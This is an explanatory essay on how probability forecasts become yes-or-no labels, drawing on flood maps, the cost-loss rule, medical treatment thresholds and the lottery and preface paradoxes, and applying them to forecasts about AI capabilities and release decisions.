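# Turning Probability Forecasts About AI Into Yes-or-No Labels

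## What a probability cutoff is

A probability cutoff is the lowest probability that a forecaster labels "yes", and the forecaster labels anything lower "no". Suppose that a flood model runs 20 times for a coming storm, and 12 of the runs put one square of the map under water. The forecast for that square is 60%. A mapmaker with a 50% cutoff marks the square as wet, and a mapmaker with a 70% cutoff marks it as dry, even though both have the same forecast.

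Forecasts about AI go through the same step. Someone estimates a 60% chance that an AI system will complete a task, or a 20% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive by 2030. By the time the forecast reaches readers, the number has become a yes-or-no label, such as "can" or "cannot", "will" or "will not". Flood maps are a convenient example of how labels are made because the probabilities are explicit and each cell on the map either floods or does not.

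### From model runs to a label

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 100% to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. In flood forecasting the number often comes from an ensemble, a set of model runs with varied inputs, and the share of runs that flood a cell serves as the cell's probability. Bharath and Elshorbagy (2018), in *Flood mapping under uncertainty*, used this method for 113 km of river in the Canadian prairies, taking the large flood of 2011 as their starting point. They drew 5,000 combinations of river flow and surface roughness, discarded 854 runs in which the model became unstable, and counted how often each pixel flooded in the remaining 4,146. In symbols:

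P = (runs in which the pixel floods) / (all successful runs)

label = "yes" if P ≥ c, otherwise "no"

where c is the probability cutoff. With only 20 runs, P moves in steps of five percentage points, so every cutoff above 55% and up to 60% gives the same map. Small conventions matter at the edges. A cell at exactly 60% is wet under a rule of "60% or more" and dry under a rule of "more than 60%". The Copernicus satellite service, which detects floods in radar images and does not forecast them, has had to settle a similar point. It combines three detection algorithms and separates flood from non-flood at a likelihood value of 50. Where one algorithm has no data and the other two disagree, the method in *Estimating ensemble likelihoods for the Sentinel-1 based Global Flood Monitoring product* (2023) marks the pixel as not flooded.

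A share of runs is a trustworthy probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the cells given a 60% chance of flooding, about 60% should flood. Meteorologists usually call this reliability, which the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines as the average agreement between forecast and observed values.

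Ensembles can fail this test badly. In *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model*, Sallam, Coe and colleagues (2026) used a generative AI model to produce 20-member flood forecasts for the Des Plaines River near Chicago. The ensemble is slightly unusual because all 20 members share the same inputs and differ only in the random noise the model starts from, so it leaves out uncertainty about the rain. The researchers compared the spread among members with the error of the members' average, taking detailed physical simulations as the truth. The ratio of spread to error is 1 in a consistent ensemble, but it was between 0.35 and 0.73 in theirs, depending on the version of the model. The members were therefore much closer to each other than to the reference. In two of the three versions, cells also flooded less often than their shares implied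 over most of the range, so Sallam and colleagues warn against reading the shares as calibrated frequencies. Applying a cutoff does not correct overconfident shares. With a 50% cutoff, the "wet" area is the set of cells that at least half of the runs flooded, which may differ from the set of cells with at least an even chance of flooding.

### The event definition is a separate choice

"Under water" needs a definition too. Sallam and colleagues count a cell as flooded when the water is deeper than 0.15 m. For the Italian town of Forlì, *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP for rapid pluvial-fluvial flood forecasting* (2026) uses a rise of 0.10 m. Such a limit is the event definition, which determines what counts as the forecast event happening. Writers on floods tend to call both this limit and the probability cutoff a threshold, so the two are easy to confuse.

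The event definition determines what the forecast is about, while the cutoff determines only how the forecast is labelled. Suppose that, for the cell that floods in 12 of 20 runs, "flooded" means 10 cm of water or more, and that the water stands at 12 cm in three of those 12 runs. If the mapmaker raises the event definition to 15 cm, those three runs no longer count, the forecast falls from 60% to 45% (9 in 20), and a 50% cutoff gives "dry". If the mapmaker instead keeps the 10 cm definition and raises the cutoff to 70%, the label also becomes "dry", but the forecast is still 60%.

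Bharath and Elshorbagy varied both the minimum depth and the minimum probability for counting a pixel as flooded. When they raised the minimum depth from 0.1 to 0.3 m, the median flooded area shrank from 7.8 to 6.8 square kilometres along a flat stretch of the Qu'Appelle River, and from 0.54 to 0.50 along a stretch of the Moose Jaw River, which runs in a narrower valley. They describe the choice of depth as subjective. In a separate exercise, they raised the minimum probability in steps from 0 to 0.99 and compared each resulting map with a national hazard map based only on terrain data. On the Moose Jaw River, agreement about flooded pixels rose by about 6% as the cutoff went up, while agreement about dry pixels fell by about 10%. The terrain map and the simulations stayed the same throughout, so readers need to know the cutoff to interpret a single figure for how well two such maps match.

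The choice of cutoff matters more when more cells have middling probabilities. In the 50-member forecast for Forlì, only 8.0% of the points on the map had a flood probability between 5% and 95%, so two mapmakers whose cutoffs both lie in that range could disagree about at most 8.0% of the points. On the Des Plaines River, the uncertain band along the flood's edge was typically a few cells wide. Both ensembles were overconfident, however (the Forlì one had a median spread-to-error ratio of 0.72). An ensemble with enough spread would probably give more cells middling probabilities, and the cutoff would then affect more labels.

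### Hits, misses and false alarms

Once the outcome is known, each label falls into one of four categories. The counts in the table come from a made-up year of daily rain forecasts that the Joint Working Group uses for teaching.

| | It rained | It did not rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "yes" | Hit: 82 | False alarm: 38 | 120 |
| Label "no" | Miss: 23 | Correct negative: 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

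A false alarm is a "yes" label for something that does not happen, and a miss is a "no" label for something that does. Here the forecaster labeled 82 of the 105 rainy days "yes", or 78%. The false alarm *ratio* is the share of "yes" labels that were wrong, which was 38 of 120, or 32%. The false alarm *rate* is the share of dry days labeled "yes", which was 38 of 260, or 15%. Overall, 83% of the labels were right, compared with 71% for writing "no" every day of the year. Always writing "no" would be right even more often for rarer events.

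Raising the cutoff can only change labels from "yes" to "no", so some hits in the table become misses and some false alarms become correct negatives. Lowering it has the opposite effect. The column totals stay at 105 and 260 either way, because the weather does not depend on the label. No cutoff removes both misses and false alarms unless every rainy day has a higher forecast probability than every dry day.

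A false alarm also does not prove that the forecast behind it was bad. A mapmaker with a 50% cutoff labels every cell with a 60% forecast wet. If those forecasts are calibrated, four in ten of these cells stay dry, and the cutoff causes those errors. Showing that the probabilities are wrong requires looking at many forecasts together.

### Hazard zones and forecast maps

Two kinds of flood map draw a line on the ground with the help of a probability, and readers often confuse them.

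One example is the flood hazard zone. United States regulations, as published in the eCFR, define an area of special flood hazard as land in the flood plain with a 1% or greater chance of flooding in any given year. The definition does not refer to a particular storm, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) generally draws these zones from engineering studies of how often floods of various heights occur, according to its page *What Are Flood Maps?*. The 1% is a policy choice. FEMA's *How to Read a Flood Insurance Rate Map (FIRM) Course Glossary* describes it as the standard that most federal and state agencies use, and the national flood insurance programme uses it to determine who needs insurance. *What is a Special Flood Hazard Area*, a page from Berkeley County, South Carolina, calls the standard a "reasonable compromise" between building restrictions that protect life and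 property and the economic benefits of building on the flood plain. A different compromise would have produced a different cutoff. The insurance maps also show a second one: FEMA's *Flood Zones* describes a band of moderate hazard that extends to the limit of the flood with a 0.2% annual chance.

A house just inside the 1% line will stay dry in most years, so being "in the zone" does not mean it will flood. The time window in the event's definition matters a good deal. If the years are independent, a 1% chance each year adds up to about a 26% chance of at least one flood in 30 years. The popular name "100-year flood" makes this easy to miss, and FEMA prefers "1-percent annual chance flood".

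The other kind is a forecast map for one coming event, like the map in the opening example. The mapmaker chooses what share of ensemble runs must flood a cell before it is coloured wet, depending on how confident they want to be. The two kinds of map can disagree completely about the same address. In a dry week, a house inside the 1% zone may have almost no chance of flooding. When an exceptional storm is approaching, a house well outside the zone may flood in 12 of 20 runs.

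The US National Hurricane Center's *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016), which is in public use, cuts a forecast at a fixed probability. The centre combines hundreds of simulations of an approaching storm to find the water height at each location that has a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded. It describes the result as a reasonable worst case and updates it every six hours. The map fixes the probability at 10% and shows how the water level varies from place to place, unlike the maps for the Des Plaines River and Forlì, which fix the water level and let the probability vary.

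Many wet-or-dry forecast maps use no probability cutoff. Baruah (2026), in *Forecast-Horizon Based Probabilistic Approach for Communicating Uncertainty in Operational Flood Inundation Mapping*, describes the operational maps of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration as "deterministic, binary". A map of this kind starts from a single predicted state of the river, and the event definition alone sets the water's edge. Hooker, Dance and colleagues (2022), in *A new skill score for ensemble flood maps*, write that such maps can lead to false alarms and missed warnings, and then to mistrust of the forecasting system. Bahramian, Sharples and colleagues (2022), in *Towards development of a seamless probabilistic flood inundation map*, recommend probabilities for similar reasons. A map made by applying a cutoff to an ensemble's probabilities looks the same as a deterministic one, so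 a reader who sees only wet and dry areas cannot tell whether a cutoff was used.

Researchers who have an ensemble may not apply the cutoff to the share of members that predict flooding. When Sallam and colleagues map hits, misses and false alarms, they average the water depth over the 20 members and count a cell as wet if the average exceeds 0.15 m. This can give a different label from a vote of the members. If four members put 1 m of water on a cell and 16 leave it dry, the average depth is 0.2 m and the cell counts as wet, although only 20% of the members flooded it.

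### Where cutoffs enter forecasts about AI

A cutoff enters the discussion of AI in four main places.

- An evaluator may report that a system "can" do tasks up to a certain length when its predicted success rate at that length is 50% or 80%, as the research organisation METR does with its time horizons.
- A forecaster who has spread probability over many years may name the median date, the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and readers may take it as the date on which the event "will" happen.
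- A survey may report the share of experts who give an outcome at least some stated probability, such as 10%.
- A developer may treat a model as dangerous because it cannot rule out that the model has a certain capability, as OpenAI has done.

The median date and the survey share both come from applying a cutoff directly to a forecaster's probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a capability a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2036 and 70% by 2045. A 50% cutoff gives 2036 and a 70% cutoff gives 2045, though the forecaster's beliefs are the same. The survey share applies the cutoff to each expert's probability separately, then counts the experts who meet it. If five experts answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, three meet a 10% cutoff and one meets a 50% cutoff.

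To measure task success, an evaluator records successes and failures on many tasks, fits a curve relating success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The percentage estimates how often attempts at tasks of that length succeed, so it is closer to the annual frequency used to define a hazard zone than to a forecaster's confidence about a single future event.

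When a developer says it cannot rule out a capability, it is in effect using a very low cutoff, because even a small chance is enough for a "yes". The developer usually does not state the probability, so an outsider who would have preferred a cutoff of 20% or 50% cannot apply it.

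## Choosing a cutoff from the costs of error

A developer who treats a model as dangerous because of a small probability may be choosing sensibly, since a miss can do far more damage than a false alarm. Weather forecasters have a standard way of turning that comparison into a cutoff, called the cost-loss rule, which dates from the early twentieth century.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that someone can protect against a harm at a cost C, which they pay whether or not the harm would have come. Without protection they lose L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't. If the harm has probability p, the average cost of each choice over many such occasions is:

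protect: C

do not protect: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise happen with probability p, it is worth taking when pL is greater than C, so the best cutoff for p is C/L. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the probability is above 10%. The loss can include human suffering, as when a governor decides whether to evacuate a city, but the rule only works if C and L are measured in the same units.

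Suppose an AI developer could delay a release for more safety work. The delay would cost $10 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, so the cutoff is 10/1,000, or 1%. A 5% chance of harm justifies the delay, but a 0.5% chance does not. If the delay would prevent only a quarter of the loss, or $250 million, the cutoff rises to 10/250, or 4%. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* shows that the rule holds for partial protection, provided L is the part of the loss that the action can prevent.

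The rule can also be written in terms of the two kinds of error. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the extra cost of acting when nothing happens, and let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the extra cost of not acting when the event does happen. Acting risks a false alarm with probability 1 − p, and not acting risks a miss with probability p. Acting is better when pM > (1 − p)F, which gives

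cutoff = F / (F + M)

In the simple case, a false alarm costs F = C. A miss costs M = L − C, because protection would still have cost C. Since F + M = L, the formula F/(F + M) again gives C/L. The cutoff is 50% only when F equals M. A 50% cutoff would treat the developer's two errors as equally costly, though a false alarm costs $10 million and a miss costs $990 million.

The formula can also be used to infer the relative costs of errors from a cutoff. Anyone who chooses a cutoff c to keep average costs down is treating a miss as (1 − c)/c times as costly as a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A 1% cutoff implies a ratio of 99 to 1.

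A cutoff of C/L minimises the average cost over many decisions. A person or firm that could not survive a single large loss has reason to act at a lower probability, and Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk in this way. His version of the rule for such users does not require prices. They state the probability of the worst outcome at which they would be indifferent between paying for protection and taking the chance, and use it as their cutoff.

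### Treatment decisions in medicine

Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the classic model by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the error-cost formula with B in place of M and H in place of F.

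Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work out an example cutoff for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, which they put at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one, 5% for an unnecessary intervention and 0% for a healthy patient left alone. Missing a cancer therefore adds 80 percentage points of harm and intervening unnecessarily adds 5, so the cutoff is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

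Their data also show the results of other cutoffs. The table applies their published error rates and costs to 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer, the same proportion as in their dataset. The last column counts deaths and severe illnesses beyond those that would occur if every label were right.

| Cutoff | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Extra deaths and severe illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
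| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 157 | 82 |

The 31% cutoff produces the fewest errors in total, but more than twice as much harm as the 6% cutoff. Choosing a cutoff to get as many labels right as possible amounts to assuming that both errors cost the same, which Wynants and colleagues say is rarely appropriate. (A perfectly calibrated model would make the fewest errors at 50%, so the 31% probably reflects imperfect calibration or chance.)

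Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat a patient. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derive two cutoffs for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cutoff, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. Both cutoffs depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. An AI developer whose forecast falls between two such cutoffs could likewise run more evaluations before labelling the model.

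Djulbegovic and colleagues say that clinicians have not used the model widely because its cutoffs often look implausible compared with what doctors do. One explanation they give is double counting. If the "disease" is defined as the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, the calculation can count the chance of that outcome twice, once as a probability and once as part of the loss.

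A similar mistake is easy to make with AI if a developer compares the probability of one event with a cutoff based on the loss from another. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability, that the capability has a 5% chance of leading to $1 billion of harm, and that a $10 million delay would prevent the harm. The chance of harm is 0.5%, which is below the 1% cutoff, so the developer should release the model. The developer can also use the capability forecast, but then L is the average harm *given* the capability, $50 million, and the cutoff is 20%. The 10% forecast is below that cutoff, so the decision is the same. Comparing the 10% forecast with the 1% cutoff would wrongly lead the developer to delay.

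### One forecast, three users

Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that, within a year, AI systems will be able to break a common kind of computer security. A hospital, an online shop and a hobby club all rely on that security, and each must decide whether to replace it now. Their ratios of C to L are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively. A public agency applies a 50% cutoff to the forecast and announces that AI systems "will not" have this ability. In the table, L is each user's own loss.

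| | Own cutoff | Average cost of replacing | Average cost of waiting | Better choice | Cost of following the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 2% | 0.02L | 0.30L | Replace | 0.28L |
| Online shop | 20% | 0.20L | 0.30L | Replace | 0.10L |
| Hobby club | 60% | 0.60L | 0.30L | Wait | 0 |

The label is wrong for the shop and the hospital. By following it, the shop loses 0.1L on average, and the hospital loses nearly 0.3 times its own L. In general, a user with a wrong label loses an average of L times the difference between the forecast and the user's own cutoff. Lowering the public cutoff to 10% would help both, but the club would then spend 0.6L to avoid an average loss of 0.3L.

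Richardson points out that nobody can choose a suitable cutoff for a user without knowing that user's ratio of cost to loss. This is the main argument for publishing probabilities and letting users choose their own cutoffs. The few ratios he cites from real decisions are all low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A label cut at 50% would suit none of them. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Allan Murphy, a pioneer in checking weather forecasts, who wrote in 1993 that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

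Richardson's evidence from rain forecasts supports a milder version of this. He compared the European weather centre's single forecast with its ensemble, five days ahead, for the winter of 2001–02. For users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6, the single forecast was no more useful than knowing how often it rains. The ensemble helped a much wider range of users when each chose their own cutoff, and it was better than the single forecast for all of them. The comparison assumes that users know their own costs and choose well, but many readers of a public forecast may not.

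Some decisions also cannot be left to individual users. A flood barrier is open or closed for everyone behind it, and a regulator either allows a release or does not. If the hospital, shop and club shared one computer system and each stood to lose L, replacing it would cost them 0.82L in total against a possible loss of 3L, so their joint cutoff would be 27%. They should replace the system on a 30% forecast, although the club would prefer to wait.

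A common cutoff also has practical advantages. Wynants and colleagues accept that fixed risk groups help in emergency medicine, where there is little time to deliberate. Dale, Ji and colleagues (2013), in *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in flood incident management*, add that a shared method should lead different duty officers to the same decision and leave a record of their reasons. Fixing the cutoff in advance also makes it harder for an organisation to change it when a forecast is inconvenient. But making a collective decision doesn't justify withholding the probability, since an agency can publish the forecast, the cutoff and the label together.

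### Setting cutoffs for flood warnings

England's Environment Agency has published a guide that applies the rule to flood barriers and warnings. *Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts* (Dale and Wicks, 2013) offers three methods as illustrations rather than fixed procedures.

In the basic method, staff choose the cutoff by judgement and local knowledge, and set it lower for preparations that use fewer resources. At the Colne Barrier in Essex, for example, one run out of 24 above the flood level (4%) could be enough to start early conversations with forecasters and the press office. Formal checks on staff availability could wait until three runs (12.5%) are above it.

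The simplified method divides the cost of an action by its average benefit. The guide works through a flood warning to a community where 15 homes are at risk:

- The agency's extra staff time costs £1,200.
- 100 people receive the warning, and half of them spend £100 each on precautions, which comes to £5,000.
- Councils and other partners spend £3,460, for a total of £9,660, which the guide rounds to £10,000.
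- Flood damage averages £12,720 per home, and multiplying by 2.6 allows for businesses, infrastructure, health and other losses. A warning at short notice prevents about 9% of the total, so the benefit is 15 × £12,720 × 2.6 × 0.09, or about £45,000.

The cutoff is 10/45, or 22%. Most of the cost falls on people outside the agency, so the cutoff would be much lower if the agency counted only its own staff time. The cutoff also depends on how much damage the warning prevents. The guide assumes that warnings more than eight hours ahead prevent 19% of the damage, and using that figure in the same calculation roughly halves the cutoff, to 11%.

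The detailed method takes account of how bad each possible flood would be, which a yes-or-no count of ensemble runs above the flood level cannot do. Staff estimate the damage at different water levels, work out the damage in each run, and act if the average exceeds the cost of acting. In a forecast for the River Severn at Bewdley from January 2007, 13 of 52 runs exceeded the flood level. The average damage over all 52 was £260,694, against about £30,000 for putting up temporary barriers, so the method recommended the barriers. The most extreme run predicted £3.7 million of damage, or about £71,000 when averaged over 52 runs, so this single run would have justified the barriers even if the other 51 had shown no damage.

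Duty officers can override the result in all three methods, but under the guide they should record why. They might override it when a festival has brought more people onto the flood plain, or when repeated false alarms have made residents less likely to respond.

### Other ways of justifying a cutoff

Many cutoffs come from convention. The 50% cutoff is appealing because "more likely than not" is easy to understand and seems neutral. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, which tests a model for detecting antibiotic-resistant infections, uses 50% as a "neutral and interpretable reference point". The paper notes that this weights false positives and false negatives equally and is not an optimised clinical cutoff. Using 50% is reasonable for reporting how a model performs, but that doesn't justify using it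 to decide who gets treatment.

Expert consensus can reflect the harm from each kind of error more closely. In 2015 the body that writes clinical guidelines for England and Wales lowered the cancer risk at which a patient should generally get an urgent referral from 5% to 3%. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, report that clinicians weighed earlier diagnosis against patients' anxiety and the load on the health service. If 3% was the right balance, a missed referral is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary one, compared with 19 times at 5%. Nicholson and colleagues doubt that one threshold suits every cancer, because a chest X-ray is cheap and fairly harmless but an endoscopy is neither.

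A forecaster can instead decide how many false alarms are tolerable and pick the cutoff that catches the most events within that limit. Dale and colleagues suggest comparing hit and false-alarm rates to choose a trigger. Such a limit makes sense if people stop listening after too many false alarms, but it doesn't account for how much harm a miss does. It is also an average over all the "yes" labels, which can hide weak cases near the cutoff. In an example from Nicholson and colleagues, about 9% of women with an abnormal result on a blood test for ovarian cancer have the disease, but the risk for a woman exactly at the cutoff is only about 1%.

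Nuclear power and aviation use acceptable-risk limits, which cap the probability of an accident according to its severity. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of sudden accidental death. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's systems to have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. Such limits don't require anyone to put a price on each death, and they protect people who live near a plant even when the benefits to everyone else are large. But they leave out the cost of meeting them, so a regulator can demand very expensive precautions for a small gain or stop at the limit when further safety would be cheap. Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI.

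### Where the rule strains

The most serious difficulty in applying this cutoff to AI is that the loss has no obvious upper bound. As L grows, the cutoff C/L shrinks towards zero. Someone who treats human extinction as infinitely bad must say "yes" to any system whose chance of causing it is above zero, and nobody can show that a system's chance is exactly zero. Every system, from a chess program to the most capable model, then gets the same label.

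One answer is to cap the loss. If L is capped at $1 trillion, the cutoff for a $10 million precaution is 0.001%. This makes the rule usable again, but the cutoff now depends on the cap. Raising the cap to $100 trillion divides the cutoff by 100, and choosing between the two caps is a moral judgement that has to be made outside the rule.

A better answer is that the precaution is worth taking if the *reduction* it brings in the probability of harm, multiplied by L, exceeds C. Delaying a chess program would hardly change the risk of extinction. Delaying a powerful model might reduce that risk, or might increase it if a less careful competitor took the lead. When the same enormous loss is possible either way, the comparison depends mainly on which choice makes it less likely. The cost of caution also rises with each system that gets a "yes", and stopping all releases would cost far more than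 $10 million. These points mean the answer is no longer automatically "yes", but the developer then has to estimate very small differences between very small probabilities.

Small probabilities are also hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 independent events a 1% chance each, but the true chance is 2%. There is a 13% chance that none of them happens, so the record could look perfect even though every forecast was half the true probability. An ensemble of 24 runs cannot produce a 1% forecast. Richardson finds that users with low cutoffs can benefit from several hundred runs when the event is rare.

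Forecasters with a long enough record can correct their probabilities. According to a forecast-verification page from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, users can also choose a cutoff from past performance, though a small sample may lead them to the wrong one. Dale and Wicks suggest a safety margin when forecasts are unreliable, such as lowering a 20% cutoff to 10%, but warn that this may produce more false alarms. Small mistakes near the cutoff cost little. If the developer with a 1% cutoff delays when the true chance of harm is 0.5%, the average loss is $5 million. Releasing when the true chance is 5% costs $40 million on average, so a forecaster who is badly overconfident about safety is a much bigger problem than one who is slightly off.

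The costs can be as uncertain as the probability. For closing the Thames Barrier to protect parts of west London, Dale and Wicks get cutoffs of 16%, 17%, 33% and 50%, depending mainly on the water level at which they assume homes begin to flood. With a 30% forecast, the barrier would close under the two lower cutoffs and stay open under the two higher ones. Under all four, it would stay open at 5% and close at 70%. Dale and colleagues recommend working out the whole range of cutoffs and giving little weight to the comparison between forecast and cutoff when the forecast falls inside that range.

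Whoever pays for protection may not be the one who suffers the loss. Suppose the developer would bear only $50 million of the $1 billion harm. Its cutoff would be 20%, while the cutoff for society as a whole would still be 1%. If the forecast were 5%, the developer would release the model even though delaying it would be better for society. Making the developer liable for more of the harm would bring the two cutoffs closer together. A regulator can also calculate the cutoff from everyone's costs, as in the flood-warning example.

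A cutoff that minimizes total cost may still divide the costs unfairly, since a large saving for many people can outweigh a severe loss for a few. Limits on each person's risk offer some protection against this. Dale and Wicks also suggest asking residents how likely a flood must be for them to want a warning. Their answers would reflect costs that an official might overlook, although neighbours with different things to lose may well give different probabilities.

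## What is lost when a probability becomes a label

A user with one decision to make loses nothing by seeing only the label if their own cutoff matches the published one. The hospital with a 2% cutoff would act the same way on a "yes" label based on that cutoff as on the 30% forecast behind it. Problems arise when people use the label for other purposes, such as comparing two risks, following a forecast over time, estimating how many events to expect or judging whether a plan will work.

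### Size and change

With a 50% cutoff, forecasts of 51% and 99% both become "yes". Suppose an evaluator gives each of 100 AI systems a 51% chance of completing a task and each of another 100 a 99% chance. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 49 systems in the first group will fail, compared with about one in the second.

Labels also distort changes in a forecast. A small revision from 49% to 51% flips the label, while a revision from 52% to 98% leaves it at "yes", even though the forecast chance of a "no" has fallen from 48% to 2%. A forecast that goes from 49% to 51%, then 48%, then 52% flips the label three times without ever moving more than four points.

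When a warning service's label changes from "yes" back to "no", the service has to withdraw a warning. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) suggests that a service which warns at several lead times should often use a higher cutoff for its early warnings, so that it retracts fewer of them. The drawback is that some people get less notice.

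### Totals and combinations

Suppose that ten dangerous capabilities each have a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and that they are independent. A 50% cutoff labels all ten "no", and each "no" is the better guess for that capability. But the expected number of arrivals is 10 × 0.3 = 3, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

A government that reads the ten labels and plans for no arrivals is planning for an outcome with a 3% chance.

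The expected number is 3 whether or not the ten capabilities are independent, but the 97% chance of at least one assumes that they are. If all ten depended on the same breakthrough and arrived together or not at all, that chance would be only 30%. The ten separate probabilities aren't enough to tell which case applies, so a reader who needs the chance of at least one should ask the forecaster for it.

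Labels can also make a plan look too promising. Suppose an AI system has to complete five steps in a row and has an 80% chance at each, independently of the others. Every step gets a "yes", but the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the whole job should get a "no". Each step would need a success rate of about 87% for the job to have an even chance, or about 97% if the job had 20 steps.

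### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have studied the five-step problem as a puzzle about belief. In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) credit John Locke with the idea that believing something means being confident enough in it. Richard Foley developed this idea as the Lockean thesis. The thesis amounts to a probability cutoff on a person's confidence, with "I believe it" as the label.

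The thesis only makes sense for cutoffs above 50%. If a developer with a 1% cutoff says "yes" to a capability that has a 30% chance of arriving, the developer means that the capability is worth acting on. "The capability will not arrive" has a 70% chance of being true, so it would also get a "yes" under that cutoff, and nobody can sensibly believe both.

High cutoffs have their own problem, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a person with a 95% cutoff believes of each ticket that it will lose. If they may combine these beliefs, they believe that every ticket will lose, which contradicts their knowledge that one will win. A higher cutoff leads to the same contradiction in a larger lottery. A 99.9% cutoff fails with 1,000 tickets, and any cutoff c below 100% fails when there are at least 1/(1 −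 c) tickets.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, from 1965, an author has checked and believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. If the book makes 300 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. The author therefore has good reason to believe each claim and also to believe that at least one is false. A long list of AI forecasts is more like the book than the lottery, because the forecasts rest on different evidence and nobody knows for certain that at least one is wrong.

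In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva presents both paradoxes as challenges to the thesis, along with the problem of merely statistical evidence. Many people would hesitate to believe from the odds alone that a ticket has lost, but would believe a newspaper's report that it lost, even though newspapers sometimes contain misprints. This problem is less relevant to the choice between labels and probabilities, because neither a label nor a bare figure of 99% shows what kind of evidence is behind it.

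Foley responds to the paradoxes by keeping the cutoff and giving up the rule that a person who believes A and believes B should believe "A and B". The author can then believe each claim without believing them all together. However, people use beliefs as premises, and without this rule they can't safely combine two premises unless they go back to the probabilities. Someone with "yes" labels for all five steps can't conclude from them that the system will finish the job. A contradiction among a person's beliefs also stops being a reason for them to give one up.

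A reader who knows the cutoff can recover a little of the lost information. If each of n claims has a probability of at least c, the chance that all are true is at least 1 − n(1 − c), whether or not they are independent. For five claims, this minimum is 95% with a 99% cutoff but zero with an 80% cutoff.

Hannes Leitgeb has argued that Foley's reply also leads to trouble when people learn things. Suppose someone believes A and believes B, but not "A and B", and then finds out that A is true. They already believed A, so it seems none of their beliefs should change. But now that A is certain, "A and B" is exactly as probable as B, so they must believe both or neither. A defender of Foley can answer that the person did learn something, since the probability of A rose from, say, 80% to 100%, but the label doesn't show this because A was labeled "believed" both before and after.

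Leitgeb's own theory keeps a cutoff and lets people combine their beliefs, but requires those beliefs to be stable. The combination of all a person's beliefs must remain more likely than not after they learn anything compatible with it. When the number of possibilities is finite, this means that each possibility the combined belief allows must be more probable than all the possibilities it rules out put together.

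The five steps have 32 possible patterns of success and failure. "All five succeed" fails the test because its probability is 33%, while the patterns it rules out total 67%. "At most one fails" also fails the test, because each pattern with a single failure has a probability of 8%, while the patterns ruled out total 26%. Apart from claims that are certain to be true, only "at least one step succeeds" passes. The test therefore does not allow a person who considers all 32 patterns to believe that step three will succeed. It does allow that belief if they consider step three alone, because success then has a probability of 80% and failure 20%.

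This dependence on how someone divides up the question is the main drawback of Leitgeb's reply. It prevents contradictions, but often by leaving claims without a label. In the lottery, a person who considers the tickets separately can't believe that any particular ticket will lose. A forecaster who already has the probabilities can more simply multiply the five 80% chances and report 33%.

### Cutting before or after averaging

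The five steps get a "yes" if the forecaster applies the cutoff to each step before combining them, and a "no" if the forecaster combines the probabilities first. The order also matters when several forecasters pool their views. Suppose three of them give a capability chances of 45%, 45% and 95%. If each applies a 50% cutoff and they then vote, the result is "no" by two to one. If they average their forecasts first, they get 62% and the result is "yes".

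A majority vote can produce a "yes" even when the average forecast is below 50%. Forecasts of 55%, 55% and 5%, for example, produce a "yes" but average about 38%. The vote ignores how far each forecast is from the cutoff, so a forecaster who says 95% has no more influence than one who says 51%.

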